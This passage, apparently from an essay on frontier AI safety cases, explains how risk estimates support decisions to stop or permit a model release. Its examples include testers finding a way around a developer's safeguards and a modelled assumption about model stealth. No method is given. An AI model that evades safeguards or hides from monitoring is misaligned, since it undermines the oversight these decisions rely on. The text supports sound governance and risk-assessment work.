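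For this use, the figure should come with the results of each change, including changes to the model's form, and a list of unresolved defeaters. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the case and how much work it would take to resolve them. Some of the most important defeaters may have no number, as with DeepMind's assumption about stealth.

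**Stopping a release** can be justified by a model that covers only part of the danger. Suppose testers find a new way around the developer's safeguards. The analysts put the chance of an attempt at 0.08 to 0.2, the chance of success at 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance that success leads to catastrophe at 0.08 to 0.2. Even the lowest values give

0.08 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.00128,

which is above the threshold. Further pathways could only add to this, so the analysts don't need to know them all. They do need to check that they haven't left out a defence that would block the attack. The figure should therefore come with evidence that the pathway is real, a defensible low estimate for each step, and an estimate of the costs and dangers of delay. A worst-case number without such evidence is not enough, because someone could produce one for almost any system.

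**Permitting a release** is the hardest use to justify, because the developer has to show that the total risk stays below the threshold. Suppose it triples its figure to 0.0003 to allow for errors in the pathway it modelled, and adds 0.0002 for pathways nobody has listed, for a total of 0.0005. If there is also a 5% chance that the tests don't carry over to real use or that the calculation contains a serious mistake, release is the better choice only if the risk in that case is below about 0.01.

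Such a figure should come with an itemized list of allowances, the reasons for each, and a comparison of test conditions with those of actual use. Outside reviewers should be able to check that the safeguards are running and publish their findings. The safety case should also name the events that would end the permission, such as the appearance of a new capability or the discovery that a safeguard is off.

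The people who give permission need to understand what they are relying on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision makers record what they do not understand about a case and whether it matters. It also calls for an explicit argument that each simplification is "true enough" for the decision in hand. For the developer's board, this would mean explaining why a chain of three steps is good enough to tell a risk of 0.0001 from one above 0.001, and who would notice if it stopped being good enough.
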